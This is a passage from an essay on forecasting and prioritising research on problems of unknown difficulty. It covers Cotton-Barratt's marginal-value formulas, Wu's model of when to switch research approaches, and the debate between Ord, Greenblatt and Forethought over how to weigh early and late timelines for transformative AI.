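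The upper bound matters little because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt thinks the upper bound will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so, as long as the problem might turn out to be easy. The tail exponent α also matters little. A Pareto prior replaces p/ln(y/z) with α/(α + 1), which varies only about fivefold across the estimates of α from mathematical conjectures (0.12 to 1.33).

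Other assumptions can reverse the choice between fusion and human values. The table uses the same method and the invented figures. Except where noted, both problems are certain to have a solution within the 10 million limit, both solutions are equally valuable, and effort on both grows at the same rate.

| Assumption | Value of a researcher-year on human values, relative to fusion |
|---|---|
| As above | 50 times |
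| Human values could take up to 10^13 researcher-years | 20 times |
| Human values needs at least 10,000 researcher-years | 7 times |
| Effort on human values doubles every year, while effort on fusion grows by 1% | 0.7 times |
| Human values has only a 1% chance of a solution within the limit | 0.5 times |
| Solving fusion is worth 100 times as much | 0.5 times |
| Human values needs at least 1 million researcher-years | 0.2 times |

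The row with a minimum of 10,000 researcher-years illustrates Cotton-Barratt's warning. The next researcher-year has no chance of solving human values, but its value falls only by a factor of about seven, because it still brings forward a solution that others will reach later. If the minimum is a million, yearly effort will be so large by the time of the solution that one researcher-year hardly changes the date.

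Fast growth in other people's effort reduces the value of working on a neglected problem in a similar way. If effort on human values doubles every year, it already receives about 700 researcher-years annually, compared with about 1,000 for fusion. The hundredfold gap in past effort is then a poor measure of how neglected the problem is now. The assumption that others won't respond to the funder could also be wrong, since extra money may attract other funders or lead them to spend elsewhere.

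Someone who pays for all the work on a problem faces a different choice, because they can do next year whatever they don't do now. A dollar spent today has a k/z chance of producing the solution a year earlier, so it is worth kB/z. A dollar saved for a year earns interest at a rate i. The funder should therefore keep spending until

z = kB/i

Cotton-Barratt's example uses an interest rate of 3% and k = 1/15, which roughly corresponds to a 50% chance of success within a thousand times the effort so far. The funder should stop when total spending reaches about twice the yearly benefit. If the yearly benefit grows by 3% a year, the funder can keep spending about a fifteenth of that benefit each year.

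### Persisting with an approach or trying another

These formulas treat every researcher-year on a problem alike, but researchers also have to decide when to give up on one approach and look for another. The economist Nicholas Wu models this decision in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). One of the paper's examples is a computer scientist trying to build general AI, who may not know which architecture will work or how large the system has to be.

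In the model, a person can think of a new approach at any time, at a cost. Each approach is valid with probability ν, independently of the others. Effort on a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate, λ_E if the problem is easy and a lower λ_H if it is hard. A flawed approach never succeeds. The person can't see which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy, so failure could mean a flawed approach or a hard problem.

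If the person knows the difficulty, the best plan is to give each approach the same amount of effort and then drop it for good. Wu's main theorem shows that if the difficulty is unknown, they should instead always work on whichever approaches have received the least effort, dividing time equally between any that are tied. Once they have n approaches, they should look for another only when each has received an effort K_n. Because K_n rises with n, they will go back to approaches they had abandoned.

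In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if the problem is easy. The person works on one approach until time 1.06, then on another until 2.12. They then divide their effort between the two until 2.25 before looking for a third.

Bayes' rule explains the return to the original approach. The probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60% by time 1.06, and to 69% by 2.12. Over the same period, the original approach's chance of being valid rises from 41% to 43%, although nobody is working on it, because a hard problem would explain its earlier failure. Its expected success rate falls by less than 1%, while that of a new approach falls by 7%, so the original approach becomes more attractive relative to a new one.

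The threshold K_n is the smallest K that satisfies

(1 − δ) S_E(K)^n φ_E(K) + δ S_H(K)^n φ_H(K) = 0

Here δ is the prior probability that the problem is hard, and S(K) is the chance that an effort K on one approach fails. The function φ(K) is the net gain from working slightly longer before looking for a new approach, if the difficulty were known. Failure is more likely on a hard problem, so S_H is larger than S_E. Both are raised to the power n, so the hard case gets more weight as n grows. Working longer on an approach is worth more in the hard case, so the thresholds rise.

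If a hard problem is still solvable, the person never stops looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known it was hard. After enough failure, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. Work on flawed approaches gives no information about the difficulty, so the person's belief about it gradually returns to the prior. If a hard problem is instead impossible, they stop after a finite number of approaches.

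Difficulty in Wu's model is a success rate, whereas Cotton-Barratt's D is a fixed amount of effort, so anyone who knew D would know exactly how much work remained. In Wu's model, someone who knew that the problem was hard would still not know whether they had a valid approach or how long it would take to succeed, and the total effort would depend on how they divided it. Wu also extends the theorem to approaches with their own success rates, which are likely to be better on easier problems. The theorem still holds as long as harder problems call for more patience with each approach.

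The person in the basic model knows both possible success rates and only has to learn which applies. A forecaster with a scale-free prior claims to know far less, so the model is more useful for planning research than for predicting when the research will succeed.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *broad timelines*, posted in March 2026, Ord argues that people preparing for advanced AI should plan for a wide range of arrival dates. He uses "transformative AI" to mean roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

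Ord bases his case for a wide range on expert disagreement rather than scale invariance. Well-informed people from different fields disagree so much that a narrow forecast would treat some of them as almost certainly wrong. Many are also very uncertain themselves. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, expects advanced AI soon, but his 80% interval for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. If the experts came to agree, Ord would lose his main reason for a wide range, but the argument from scale invariance would be unaffected. A Pareto prior also gives a different forecast from Ord's. With α = 1 and counting from 1956, it gives only a 15% chance of success by 2038.

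Ord concludes that governments should do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI, because waiting until the uncertainty is resolved would leave them only crude emergency measures. He also thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as starting a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time after they account for AI's possible arrival.

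The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the strongest reply in the comments. He agrees with much of the post but thinks that most people should focus on scenarios where general AI arrives early, because work has more leverage in them. Fewer people are working on the problem now, and it is easier to design measures for a world that has changed little. He also thinks that an early arrival would be more dangerous and that work usually achieves more when the danger is greater. MIRI based its advice to favour short-term strategies on the shape of a Pareto distribution, but Greenblatt's argument would apply to a distribution of any shape.

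We can compare the two positions by assuming that work aimed at each period has logarithmic returns. The best plan then gives each period a share of total effort proportional to its probability times the leverage of work aimed at it. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, work aimed at those years should get more than half of the effort only if its leverage is over four times as high as that of work aimed at later years. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, and at that probability any advantage in leverage is enough. The two forecasts are of different events, but much of the disagreement seems to be about probabilities.

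Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also questions the claim about leverage. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives people who work on AI risk more time to gather money, staff and knowledge. Forethought cites growth of 10% to 25% a year for the effective altruism community, which would multiply resources two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by up to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the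 2035 case.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if automation is two to ten years away. Researchers who can start immediately should focus on the early part of that range and funders on the later part, since large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Work to improve the future in other ways probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

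In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), an interview, Ord accepted that work aimed at early dates is more neglected and more concrete, but he rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that pay off within a year or two. He preferred that different people specialise in different dates. An individual can then bet on one date without the whole field making the same bet.
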